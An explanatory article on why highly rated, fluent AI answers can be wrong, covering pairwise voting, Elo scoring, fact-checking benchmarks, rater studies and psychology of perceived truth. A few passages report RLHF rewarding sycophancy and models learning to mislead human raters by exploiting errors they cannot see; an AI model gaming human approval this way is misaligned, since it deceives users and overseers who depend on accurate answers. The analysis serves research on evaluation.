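# Preference scores versus factual correctness: why fluent, highly rated answers can be wrong

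## What preference scores and correctness measure

Language models are the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People can judge a model's answers by how much they like them or by whether the answers are true. A preference score is a number that summarizes people's reactions to one answer or to a whole model. An answer is factually correct if its statements agree with a reference answer, an expert's review or checked sources. AI developers use preference scores to rank and train models, so it matters how closely the scores match factual correctness.

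Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI answers, describes a real vote on two answers to whether a 9-inch round cake pan can replace a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The voter chose a confidently worded answer that the pans are equal in size over a plainer, correct answer that they hold different volumes. The round pan has a base of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, but working that out takes a moment. Surge attributes the choice to the wrong answer's more confident look. That is a guess, since voters don't give reasons, and Surge has a commercial interest in doubting free public votes.

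### From reactions to a score

Researchers call the people who score or compare answers raters. An expert rater is one with professional knowledge of the subject.

The simplest way to collect a preference is to ask a rater for a number. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowd workers rate answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, used a scale of 1 to 100 and showed each participant answers from up to four models to the same opening message. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people and found that the median gap between the highest- and lowest-rated answers in a conversation was 52 points. Scores are hard to compare across raters because one person's 70 may be another's 85. Chat products collect a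 coarser signal through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which record only the opinions of users who choose to click, usually about a single answer shown without an alternative.

In a pairwise vote, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks one, instead of rating each on a scale. The best-known collection comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors type any question and compare replies from two unnamed models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose this design because they could not hold so many different users to one grading standard. Voters who can't decide may press "tie" or "both are bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking. Arena reports more than 82 million votes in total.

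The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such votes into one strength score per AI model. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If models A and B have equal strengths, the probability that A wins is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. In practice, a computer estimates the strengths by searching for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. The formula uses only differences in strength, so adding the same amount to every model's strength doesn't change the probabilities. Statisticians therefore fix the scale by setting one model's strength to zero.

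Leaderboards usually show the result on a scale borrowed from chess, named after the chess master Arpad Elo:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The formula gives the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with one unit of Bradley–Terry strength equal to about 174 Elo points. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or ten wins in eleven contests, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Chess federations update a player's rating after each game or event, which suits players who improve or decline. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, which then ran the site, explains that the site dropped this procedure because most models stay fixed after release, so the order of the votes need not matter. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Arena can also include length and formatting in the calculation to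 separate their effect from a model's score, a correction called style control.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, some with planted mistakes, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to cope with stress. Crowd workers gave answers of about 100 words with several major factual errors an Elo rating of 1025, and correct answers of about 50 words a rating of 970. That 55-point gap means the answer with errors should win about 58% of the time. A panel of 20 annotators who were more careful reversed the order, rating the answers with errors 892 and the short correct ones 1029, which means the correct answer should win about 69% of the time. Wu and Aji call this panel experts, but its members qualified by holding a master's degree from an English-speaking country and did not have to know the subject.

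Neither formula accounts for whether an answer is true, so a vote for a false answer adds to a model's strength just as a vote for a true one does. The score also only compares models with each other, so the top model and all its rivals may be wrong on the same question.

### Checking whether an answer is true

When a question has one short, settled answer, a checker can write that answer down in advance and compare replies with it. SimpleQA, a question set that OpenAI released in 2024, works this way. A typical question asks for the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, and the reference answer is June 24, 1896. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which means that the model being tested declined to answer or said it did not know. The final score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted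 questions answered correctly, so abstentions and wrong answers both lower the score.

This method can be no better than its references. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. It removed many as near-duplicates; 119 questions, for example, asked when a Colombian municipality was founded. Of the 1,218 questions left after earlier rounds of filtering, it dropped 145 because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. Wrong references can also be copied into later tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) audited seven widely used test sets and traced some of the errors to older sets that the builders had copied from. In one item on business etiquette in Japan, the answer labeled as better included the false claim that women there should lead meetings.

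Matching an answer to the reference can also introduce errors. For example, the reference for how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour is 200, and Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA's grader graded replies like "three per minute, or 180" inconsistently. Simpler, rule-based software errs mostly by being too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such tools, reports an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, most often differing from the reference in language, formatting or notation.

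Many answers run to several paragraphs and have no reference answer, so someone who knows the subject has to read them. An expert can notice a misplaced emphasis or a dangerous omission that an answer key would not reveal. But this kind of review takes time and money. Wu and Aji could collect their panel's votes on only 200 of 5,280 pairs, even though the panel was not made up of specialists. Outsiders also struggle to check the experts. Land and Bikel treated the labels of GPQA Diamond, a difficult test written by experts, as correct when they measured their method's accuracy, because judging the labels takes specialist knowledge. Hosking and colleagues, who did their own expert checking, caution that their judgements are not strictly unbiased.

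*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) is a method that splits an answer into claims, single statements that can each be checked separately, and scores it by the share of claims that are supported. The test used short biographies, with Wikipedia as the source for checking. A ChatGPT biography of that time contained about 35 claims, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so marking whole sentences true or false would have been too crude. Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, and pairs of checkers agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on which model wrote the biography.

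Every claim counts equally in this score, so a wrong middle name lowers it as much as a wrong drug dose. Omissions do not lower it, which favours short and vague answers. An unsupported claim is also not necessarily a hallucination, meaning a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Min and colleagues' checkers marked down a sentence about an actor's gifts to charity because Wikipedia did not mention them, but the gifts may well have been real.

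Splitting can also distort the meaning, though perhaps less than expected. A hand check for *VetScore* (2026), a system for verifying veterinary answers, found problems in 11 of 120 passages, most of them minor. Half-truths are harder to deal with. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a separate category for claims that the evidence appears to support until missing conditions or context are taken into account. An answer might list five true things about a drug, leave out the one circumstance in which it is dangerous, and still score 100% on a count of true claims.

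### From ratings to a training target

Developers also use ratings to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's ratings or votes and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a new answer. For pairwise votes, the usual tool is again the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model gives each answer a number, and training adjusts these numbers until the differences between them fit people's choices. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly.

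The target is therefore a predicted rating, which reflects the truth only so far as raters noticed it and cared about it. This can also reward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The six reward models in Land and Bikel's audit scored modestly above their own averages on tests of human preference, and modestly below them on multiple-choice tests with a right answer, such as mathematics problems. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) distinguishes the answers that people prefer from a model from those they would write themselves, and shows that training towards the preferred answers can make a model less human-like.

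### Liking, belief, reliance and truth

Much confusion in this field comes from measuring one thing and reporting another. A preference score records whether a rater likes an answer. It does not measure whether the rater believes the answer or relies on it, by acting on it or adopting it as their own view. Whether the answer is true does not depend on any of these. In the cake pan case, the voter liked the wrong answer. It is less clear whether they believed it, and they relied on it only if they went on to pour the batter.

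Hosking and colleagues designed their study to keep most of these apart. One group of workers gave overall ratings, a different group marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset of answers themselves. Even so, how much workers liked an answer seems to have affected whether they believed it. As an attention check, the team included answers that the same model had written for a different question. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. Readers can also dislike and disbelieve a true answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda.

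When a study asks people to judge truth directly, the false positive rate is a useful measure of how often raters accept wrong answers as correct. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (2026), 21 people each reviewed one answer with a factual error, and one person spotted it. If failing to spot the error counts as accepting the answer, the false positive rate was 95%. The sample was tiny, but six of the same 21 people noticed when another answer broke a requirement in the user's request. Research on belief often discusses assertiveness, which is how confident an answer sounds whether or not it is true, and fluency, which is how smoothly and naturally it reads.

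Participants in PRISM gave factuality an average importance of 88.7 out of 100, slightly below helpfulness and slightly above fluency. Chen and colleagues found that length, formatting and the wording of refusals tracked the ratings at least as strongly as text features meant to represent the qualities people said they valued. The data can't show whether people reward padding over facts, because the stand-in for factuality came from the text alone, with no check of whether any statement was true. When Chen and colleagues replaced the text features with other participants' impressions of each model, stated priorities and ratings lined up better. This suggests that people do reward what looks factual to readers, but those impressions measure what readers believe rather than whether the answers are correct.

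Measuring whether people rely on an answer requires a different kind of study, which tracks what they do after reading it. Someone may enjoy a chatty answer but still look the matter up elsewhere, or may paste a dull one straight into a report.

### What preference adds

Fact-checking is of little use for many of the questions people ask. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, contrast "When was Netflix founded?" with "What should I name my child?", which has no reference answer. Chiang and colleagues add that for many complex tasks, a definitive right answer is hard or even impossible to establish. In such cases, people's reactions may be the best evidence available.

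The share of ordinary use that involves factual claims depends on how one counts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* includes a review of 50 conversations, most of them about recommendations, feelings or general questions of politics and morals. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those included an error. Arena, which extracts claims automatically, found a checkable claim in at least one of the two answers in 76% of its text comparisons. The samples and methods differ, but the figures are easier to reconcile than they look because a reply can contain factual claims even when the request isn't a factual question. A weekend itinerary, for example, will include opening hours.

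Even on plainly factual questions, people want an answer that is relevant, clear and tolerable in tone, and ratings measure much of this. Of the ten kinds of error that Hosking and colleagues tracked, refusing a reasonable request lowered overall ratings the most, even though a refusal contains no factual errors. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) argues that the easiest way for a model to avoid being wrong is to make no claims, which is useless. It also argues that people would choose a sparse answer that is entirely true over a rich one that is 90% true only when the stakes are extremely high. A patient asking about a dose might choose the sparse answer even at lower stakes.

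## Theory: how a wrong answer can win

Suppose that a correct answer meets a better-written wrong one in a pairwise vote. The rater notices the error with probability d and then picks the correct answer. A rater who misses the error goes by the writing and picks the wrong answer with probability s. The wrong answer then wins with probability

P(wrong answer wins) = (1 − d) × s

If raters notice 30% of errors and otherwise choose the better-written but wrong answer 70% of the time, it wins 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of votes. On the Elo scale, the correct answer leads by about 7 points, which is close to a tie. If raters notice 80% of errors and nothing else changes, the wrong answer wins 14% of votes and the correct one leads by about 315 points.

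The wrong answer wins a majority only if d is below 1 − 1/(2s), which is about 29% when s = 0.7. Even if the better-written answer won every time an error went unnoticed, the wrong answer would lose its majority once raters noticed more than half the errors. The formula also gives an upper limit on how often raters in a real study noticed errors. The ratings from Wu and Aji's crowd workers implied that longer answers with errors beat short correct ones 58% of the time. In this model, 1 − d must then be at least 0.58, so errors decided at most 42% of those votes. The more careful panel's ratings implied a win rate of 31%, so errors decided at most 69% of its votes.

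The model leaves out several factors. A rater may notice an error and still prefer that answer, because the mistake looks minor or the rest is more useful. If raters do this one time in five when they notice the error, then at d = 0.8 the wrong answer wins 0.14 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 30% of votes instead of 14%, and the correct answer's lead falls from 315 Elo points to about 147. Raters may also object to true statements, which reduces the correct answer's share of votes. In practice both answers often contain mistakes, and each extra mistake raises the chance that the rater notices at least one. If a rater has a 10% chance of noticing each of three errors, d for the whole answer is about 27%. The formula also doesn't account for ties, and it uses the same d for a nurse and a passer-by rating answers to a question about drug doses.

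The most serious omission is probably that good writing may change d as well as s. If two equally well-written answers give d = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the wrong one wins 25% of votes. Polishing the wrong answer until s reaches 0.7 raises its share to 35%. If the polish also hides the error and d drops to 0.3, the share rises to 49%.

### The cost of checking

Noticing an error usually takes work, like comparing the areas of two cake pans, while a confident tone is obvious immediately. Hosking and colleagues therefore expected raters to take shortcuts and judge by surface qualities more than by facts. Their data are consistent with facts being harder to judge. When several workers marked the same answers, their agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

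People check answers lightly even when they have the tools to check them thoroughly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran a pilot in which students with programming experience judged programs written by a language model. The students could run each program on test inputs of their own, but they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The official test suites for the same kind of problem averaged 34 tests. A program that failed only on large inputs would probably have got past the students.

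Raters often have little reason to check facts. A volunteer who votes on a public site gains nothing from being right, and a worker who is paid a flat fee per comparison earns less per hour by looking things up.

### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

A rater who doesn't check an answer has to judge it by something else, such as how easy it feels to take in. Psychologists call this feeling of ease processing fluency. Fluency in the ordinary sense is a quality of the text, but smooth text tends to produce the feeling in the reader.

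In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether this feeling affects judgements of truth. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance predicts and the clear ones significantly more often. The color of a statement has no bearing on whether it is true, so the design isolates the effect of ease of reading quite well. But the effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

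The effect of text contrast on truth judgments may also be fragile. Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies with high- and low-contrast text, reported in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which suggests they were easier to read, but did not judge them true more often. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published studies, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

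Repetition is a much better-supported source of ease. *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) was the first study of what psychologists now call the illusory truth effect. In three sessions two weeks apart, students rated how sure they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements were plausible, but few students would have known the answers. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest metal, and one false statement was that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. Some statements appeared in every session. Ratings of these repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others stayed the same.

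Later work has confirmed the effect many times. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, fixed their design and analysis in advance and tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first saw the statements. The effect appeared at all four intervals, and the average truth rating was 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that people rated statements as truer the more often they had seen them.

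Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies with null results that seemed to be missing from the literature, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. The effect varied a lot between studies. It was 0.41 for trivia-style statements and 0.17 for news headlines, and earlier research had found no reliable effect for extremely implausible statements.

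The task at first exposure mattered more. The later effect was 0.47 when people read passively, but only 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they had to judge whether each statement was true. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, but marking particular statements as false reversed the effect on average. This suggests that asking people who rate AI answers a specific question about truth may help more than a general reminder to be careful. The evidence is indirect, because raters usually see an answer only once. Repetition would help a wrong answer mainly when it contains a common mistake that the rater has seen before.

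These effects are too small to raise s to 0.7 by themselves. When two bell-shaped distributions are 0.37 standard deviations apart, a random draw from the higher one exceeds a random draw from the lower one about 60% of the time. When they are 0.13 apart, it does so about 54% of the time. If ease moved votes between answers by the same amounts, s would be 0.60 or 0.54. With d at 0.3, the wrong answer would then win 42% or 38% of votes, well short of a tie.

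Confidence is another cue that raters can use without checking anything. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertively worded answers. A rater may also like an answer more simply because it is better organized, friendlier and more detailed than its rival.

### The Dr Fox lecture

A 1973 experiment shows that engaging delivery can earn high ratings for a lecture with no real content. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor and introduced him to a group of university teachers as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behavior. His hour-long lecture was called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". According to *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a review of research on the experiment, the researchers had taken a popular article on game theory and filled it with invented concepts,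 false inferences and contradictions. The actor added lively gestures and jokes. Two more groups watched the lecture on film. All three audiences, 55 people in total, rated it clearly positively, and the researchers concluded that Dr Fox had seduced them into believing that they had learned something.

The study had no comparison lecture and no test of learning, so it could not show how much the delivery affected the ratings. In 1975, Ware and his colleague Reed Williams added both, using six recorded lectures by the same actor, one lively and one dull at each of three levels of content. According to the abstract that Discover reprinted, 207 students rated the lectures and took a 26-question test. When the delivery was dull, ratings rose with the amount of content. When it was lively, students rated the lectures with little content as highly as those with a lot. But students who saw the lively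 versions also scored higher on the test, so enthusiasm was some evidence of learning. Strømsø also describes a 1982 meta-analysis of 12 such studies, which found that enthusiasm had a large effect on ratings and a much smaller one on learning, while content had the opposite pattern.

*Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales* (Marsh and Ware, 1981) reanalysed two of the experiments and split the ratings into five parts, such as the lecturer's enthusiasm and knowledge. Without an incentive to learn, students let the delivery affect all five parts more than the content did. In the condition most like a real class, where students had an incentive to learn, the delivery affected only their ratings of enthusiasm, and the content affected their ratings of the lecturer's knowledge. In the voting model, an incentive seems to raise d. Most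 people who vote on AI answers for free are more like the students without an incentive.

In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original film to new groups of students, and every group again rated it favorably. This time the questionnaire also asked whether the students had learned anything, and most said they had not. Peer and Babad took this to rule out the original claim of seduction. Strømsø is less sure, since about 30% of the students did think they had learned something. Students who already knew some game theory recognized that the content was meaningless but still found Dr Fox engaging and entertaining. Their ratings resemble the case that the simple model leaves out, in which a rater notices the problem and rewards the answer anyway.

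### When these cues are reasonable

It would be odd if people relied on cues that had never served them well. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that ease is often a reasonable guide, and they use Bayes' theorem to work out when:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

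Here P(true | easy) is the probability that a statement is true, given that it is easy to take in. Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has come across before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally easy to take in. The two "easy" terms then cancel, leaving P(true) on the right-hand side. So a person who believes statements that feel familiar will be right more often than not, as long as most of the statements they have come across are true.

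Their worked example assumes that 90 of 100 familiar statements are true and that people accept 60 of the 100. The 60% rate comes from an experiment in which 71 students judged statements they had seen half an hour earlier and called 58.7% of them true. A person who accepts 60% regardless of content will accept 54 of the 90 true statements and reject 4 of the 10 false ones. That makes 58 correct judgements, compared with 90 for someone who accepts every statement.

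Reber and Unkelbach give reasons to think that most everyday statements are true, though they have no direct count. Speakers usually say what they believe. A factual question also has one true answer and countless false ones, so the true height of the Great Pyramid should come up more often than any particular wrong figure, unless one mistake has become established. And true statements fit together. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* makes the similar point that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, so ease can reflect a real strength. But people are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its source.

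The argument gives less support to using ease in a pairwise vote. A rater choosing between one correct and one wrong answer starts from even odds, so ease helps only if correct answers read more easily than wrong ones. Suppose that 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones read easily. An answer that reads easily then has a 60% chance of being correct. If both figures are 60%, the chance is 50%, the same as guessing. Human writers often reveal that they don't know a subject by writing about it badly, but language models can write true and false sentences in much the same polished prose, which brings the two percentages closer together.

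People can learn to associate fluency with falsehood. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, trained participants on statements they already knew to be true or false, such as "A day has 24 h." For one group, color contrast made all the true statements hard to read and all the false ones easy to read. When those participants later judged unfamiliar statements, they called the hard-to-read ones true more often. The effect of training with color contrast also carried over to repeated statements. Raters could perhaps learn to distrust polished answers in the same way, but they would need to find out when they had chosen a polished answer that was wrong, and people who vote between two AI answers rarely find out.

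### Choosing the top-rated answer

An imperfect score can describe a set of answers well enough and still do harm when someone uses it to choose among them. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Wen and colleagues apply this law to human approval, which they say becomes a less accurate guide to correctness once developers train a model to win it.

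Suppose a model produces three kinds of answer to a hard question. Sixty percent are correct, and raters give them 7 out of 10. Another 38% are plainly wrong and get a 4. The remaining 2% are also wrong, but raters miss the errors and give them a 9 because they are so well written. The score is quite informative, since almost all wrong answers rank below all correct ones. A developer now generates several answers and keeps the highest-rated one.

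| Answers to choose from | Average rating of the chosen answer | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 60% |
| 4 | 7.1 | 90% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 82% |
| 30 | 7.9 | 55% |
| 100 | 8.7 | 13% |

Selecting the highest-rated of four answers mostly eliminates plain mistakes. But a set of a hundred probably includes at least one of the rare, persuasive wrong answers, which gets the highest rating whenever it appears. The average rating rises with every row of the table, so a developer who looked only at ratings would see steady progress.

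Selection does not always end this badly. Suppose the rating is the sum of accuracy and style, which follow independent bell curves of equal width. The highest-rated of 10 answers will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in both accuracy and style, and the highest-rated of 100 will be about 1.8 above in both. Half of the rise in the rating comes from style, and the gap between rating and accuracy widens, but accuracy keeps improving. Choosing from more answers still helps if the very highest-rated ones are mostly correct, but eventually hurts if they are mostly errors that raters can't see.

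RLHF also selects strongly for high scores, and the reward model adds a second imperfect score to the raters' own. Wen and colleagues argue that exploiting the reward model alone is less harmful than exploiting the raters' blind spots. If training produces gibberish that the reward model scores highly, people will notice and reject it. They have no such protection against answers whose flaws they can't see.

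### What a weak correlation can mean

Researchers often use a correlation to summarize how well ratings track correctness. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither rises or falls steadily with the other. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the correlation between people's verdicts and actual correctness was 0.49. The verdicts of two people on the same programs correlated at only 0.63, so much of the shortfall from 1 may be ordinary disagreement between raters. A low correlation can have at least three causes, and only one of them is that raters are bad at spotting errors.

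Raters may be missing errors. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are correct, and careless raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones (their false positive rate). The correlation between approval and correctness is then 0.25. If more careful raters also approve 90% of the correct answers but only 20% of the wrong ones, the correlation is 0.70.

The correlation may also be low because nearly all the answers are correct, which leaves little variation for the ratings to track. If the careful raters judge 1,000 answers, of which 990 are correct, they catch 8 of the 10 errors, the same rate as before, but they also reject 99 correct answers. The correlation drops to 0.23, slightly below that of the careless raters on the mixed set. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accept, is still 20%, which makes it the better figure to compare across studies. Hosking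 and colleagues had a similar problem. Harmful content and poor grammar had no measurable effect on overall ratings in their data, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of the answers, so the result is weak evidence about whether raters mind them.

Finally, a researcher may have calculated the correlation across models instead of across answers. For example, suppose three models each answer 100 questions. Raters score each model's correct answers two points higher than its wrong ones, but they also prefer the style of the less accurate models.

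| Model | Correct answers | Rating when correct | Rating when wrong | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 6 | 4 | 5.8 |
| B | 75% | 7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| C | 60% | 8 | 6 | 7.2 |

Raters do reward correctness, so accuracy and rating have a correlation of 0.63 across the 300 individual answers. Across the three models, however, the correlation between accuracy and average rating is −1, which could be misread as a preference for false answers. A leaderboard built from these ratings would rank the models in reverse order of accuracy. Which correlation to use depends on whether the question is about raters or rankings.

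A correlation across models can also overstate how well raters detect errors. Suppose three models are correct 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and raters give every answer from the first model a 5, from the second a 6 and from the third a 7, whether it is right or wrong. The correlation between accuracy and rating across models is 1, although the raters can't tell a right answer from a wrong one by the same model. Any comparison of two leaderboards, such as Arena's rankings for preference and factuality, has this limitation because it compares models rather than individual answers. Such comparisons also tend to include few models. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9.

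## Controlled studies of raters and readers

In everyday use, a confident answer may also be longer, better organized and more accurate than its rival, so it's unclear from a vote what the voter was responding to. Researchers therefore control what varies, by having a model rewrite its answers in another tone or by planting mistakes in them, and compare people's reactions. Some participants are paid raters, and others are readers who use an answer to form a view or complete a task.

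### Tone and unnoticed mistakes

Hosking and colleagues studied the problem in 2023, with models that are now long outdated. Their first experiment covered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four models wrote some of these texts, and the rest were existing human-written texts for the same tasks. Workers on the recruitment site Prolific saw two texts at a time. One group gave each text an overall score, and the other marked ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, misstating information from the request, repetition, irrelevance and refusing a reasonable request.

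The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score, using a method called Lasso regression. It treats the score of a text as

score = b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here b is the expected score of a text without errors. Each e is 1 if the markers found that kind of error and 0 if they didn't, and each w is the number of points that the error takes off the score. The method fits the weights to the scores but penalizes large weights, which sets those with little support to exactly zero. Six of the ten kinds of error kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual mistakes and misstatements of the request had much smaller ones. The penalty shrinks the weights of rare errors most, and refusals were rarer than factual mistakes (about 2% of texts against 6%), so the penalty can't explain why refusal had the largest weight.

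The small weight for factual mistakes is harder to interpret. Raters may have noticed the mistakes and not minded much, or they may have missed them. The other group may also have marked the wrong texts, which would make any effect look smaller than it was. Suppose 20% of texts contain a factual mistake but the markers flag only 4%, roughly the share flagged in the second experiment. If every flag is right, about 17% of the unflagged texts also contain a mistake, and the regression recovers 83% of the true effect. If half the flags are wrong, it recovers only 31%. The markers flagged factual mistakes in 8.3% of the human-written texts, more than for any of the models (4.2% to 6.9%). The human writers may have been less accurate, or the markers may have been less suspicious of the models' prose.

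In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about tone. Models were told to answer cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable, or to use either simple or complex language. When asked about making sloe gin, one model with the cautious instruction said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. With the authoritative instruction, the same model began with "Sure!" and gave a recipe.

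Separate groups of workers scored 1,500 answers, marked the errors in them and rated how assertive they sounded. Telling a model what tone to use can also change how many mistakes it makes, so the researchers checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone requested | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
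| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the crowd found them less than a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones. If the researchers were right, the crowd missed the errors in at least 43% of the wrong cautious answers, 79% of the wrong answers in the models' usual tone and 91% of the wrong assertive answers. These are minimums because the crowd may also have marked some correct answers as wrong.

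The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour. The typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, which left little time for searching.

The main weakness is that the researchers checked the answers themselves, knowing what they expected to find, and assertive answers are easy to recognize. The sample was also small. The 300 answers were split among five instructions, about 60 for each, so every percentage in the right-hand column is based on about 15 wrong answers or fewer. The gap between the crowd and the researchers is wide enough that some mistakes in the checking would not eliminate it. The evidence that an assertive tone makes models less accurate is weaker, because part of the difference probably comes from length.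 The cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer statements that could be wrong.

An assertive tone also hid other faults. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of assertive answers, while the crowd found it in 1.2%. Complex language didn't have the same effect on judgements of fact. Both groups found slightly fewer factual errors in complex answers than in simple ones. The crowd found them in 4.4% of complex answers and 5.1% of simple ones, and the researchers in 18.6% and 25.0%.

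Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but the direction of cause is unclear. People may like an answer more when it sounds confident, or good answers may tend to sound more confident. The cautious instruction produced the lowest scores, which favors the first explanation. But it also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and people dislike refusals whatever their tone.

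Marking errors also seems to have changed what people thought of the answers. In the first experiment, the workers who had looked for errors also gave overall scores, which followed almost every kind of error more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. Hosking and colleagues take this as evidence that a checklist influences the final score. This result doesn't show that the scores became more accurate, because the comparison relies on errors the same workers marked.

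### Planted mistakes

When researchers plant the mistakes, they know which answer is wrong without relying on an expert. Wu and Aji did this with questions that needed no special knowledge. Their 377 crowd workers had each completed more than 5,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%, and they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a vote. The Elo ratings give the expected rate at which a correct answer of about 100 words beats each of five weaker versions.

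| Weaker version | Wins for the correct answer, crowd workers | Wins for the correct answer, careful panel |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Correct facts, poor grammar | 61% | 58% |
| Correct facts, half the length | 67% | 68% |

When both answers were equally long, the crowd workers favored the correct one, but only weakly. Several major errors counted against an answer slightly less than poor grammar did, and about half as much as being short did. The panel penalized the short answer about as much as the crowd did, but judged better overall because it penalized errors more heavily.

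These ratings allow a rough estimate of how often people noticed the errors. In the simple voting model, the wrong answer wins only if the rater misses the error, and then with probability s. Here both answers came from GPT-4 and had the same length, so s should be about 0.5. The crowd gave 41% of its votes to the answer with major errors, which implies that crowd raters noticed something wrong about 19% of the time. The same calculation gives about 65% for the panel.

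The crowd's estimate also helps explain why long answers with major errors beat short correct ones 58% of the time. If the crowd missed the errors 81% of the time, it must have chosen the longer answer in about 71% of those cases. It chose the longer answer at a similar rate, 67%, when both were correct, so a preference for longer answers and a failure to notice errors are enough to explain the result. The same calculation for the panel gives an implausible 90%, but the panel's ratings are less precise because they rest on only 200 votes spread over twelve versions.

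Some of the crowd workers were probably not reading closely, despite their records and the 20-second wait. One of the answers with major errors advised people under stress to watch Netflix for at least five hours and take up "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Most people would find that odd without looking anything up, so the effort of checking facts does not easily explain the crowd's poor performance.

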